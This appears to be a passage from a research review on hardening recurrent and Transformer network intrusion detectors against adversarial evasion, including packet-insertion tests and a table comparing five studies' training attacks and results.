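An adaptive test of the packet-reading LSTM could allow the same changes but use random starting delays, larger penalty weights and many more steps. If the detector can raise an alarm before the flow ends, the attack should also keep the score low at every packet. A further test could let the attacker insert packets, which is especially relevant to recurrent detectors because every extra packet updates their memory. With the forget-gate value of 0.9 from the earlier example, 20 inserted packets would reduce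 an item in memory to about 12% of its original strength. Hartl and colleagues kept the number of packets fixed during training, so the LSTM could not learn to resist insertion.

The evidence also covers only detectors that learn from labelled attacks. The recurrent predictors and autoencoder that Longari and colleagues tested learn from normal traffic alone, so the usual adversarial training procedure has no malicious examples to alter. A defender would need a different training objective to harden them, and success with a supervised LSTM doesn't show that this objective would work.

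The table compares the four studies that hardened LSTMs with the Transformer:

| Study | Model and input | Training attack | Test attack | Result under attack | Unaltered traffic | Valid changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartl and colleagues | LSTM, packets | Carlini–Wagner | same search, recomputed | few flows altered in most categories | accuracy unchanged, precision slightly lower | mostly, but not replayed |
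| Abou Khamis and Matrawy | LSTM, five flow features | one of five methods | same method, new examples | improved, but weaker for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on UNSW-NB15 | 96% accuracy before hardening | no |
| Li and colleagues | LSTM, car signals | fast gradient sign or BIM | same two methods | about 99% accuracy | about 99% accuracy | no |
| Dang and colleagues | LSTM, car signals | fast gradient sign or BIM | both, plus two unseen DeepFool attacks | 15–65% accuracy on unseen attacks, 93–99% with selection | 98–99% accuracy | no |
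| Nayak | Transformer, flow records | PGD | bounded changes, method unnamed | 0.839 precision–recall area at a budget of 1 | 0.956 precision–recall area | no |
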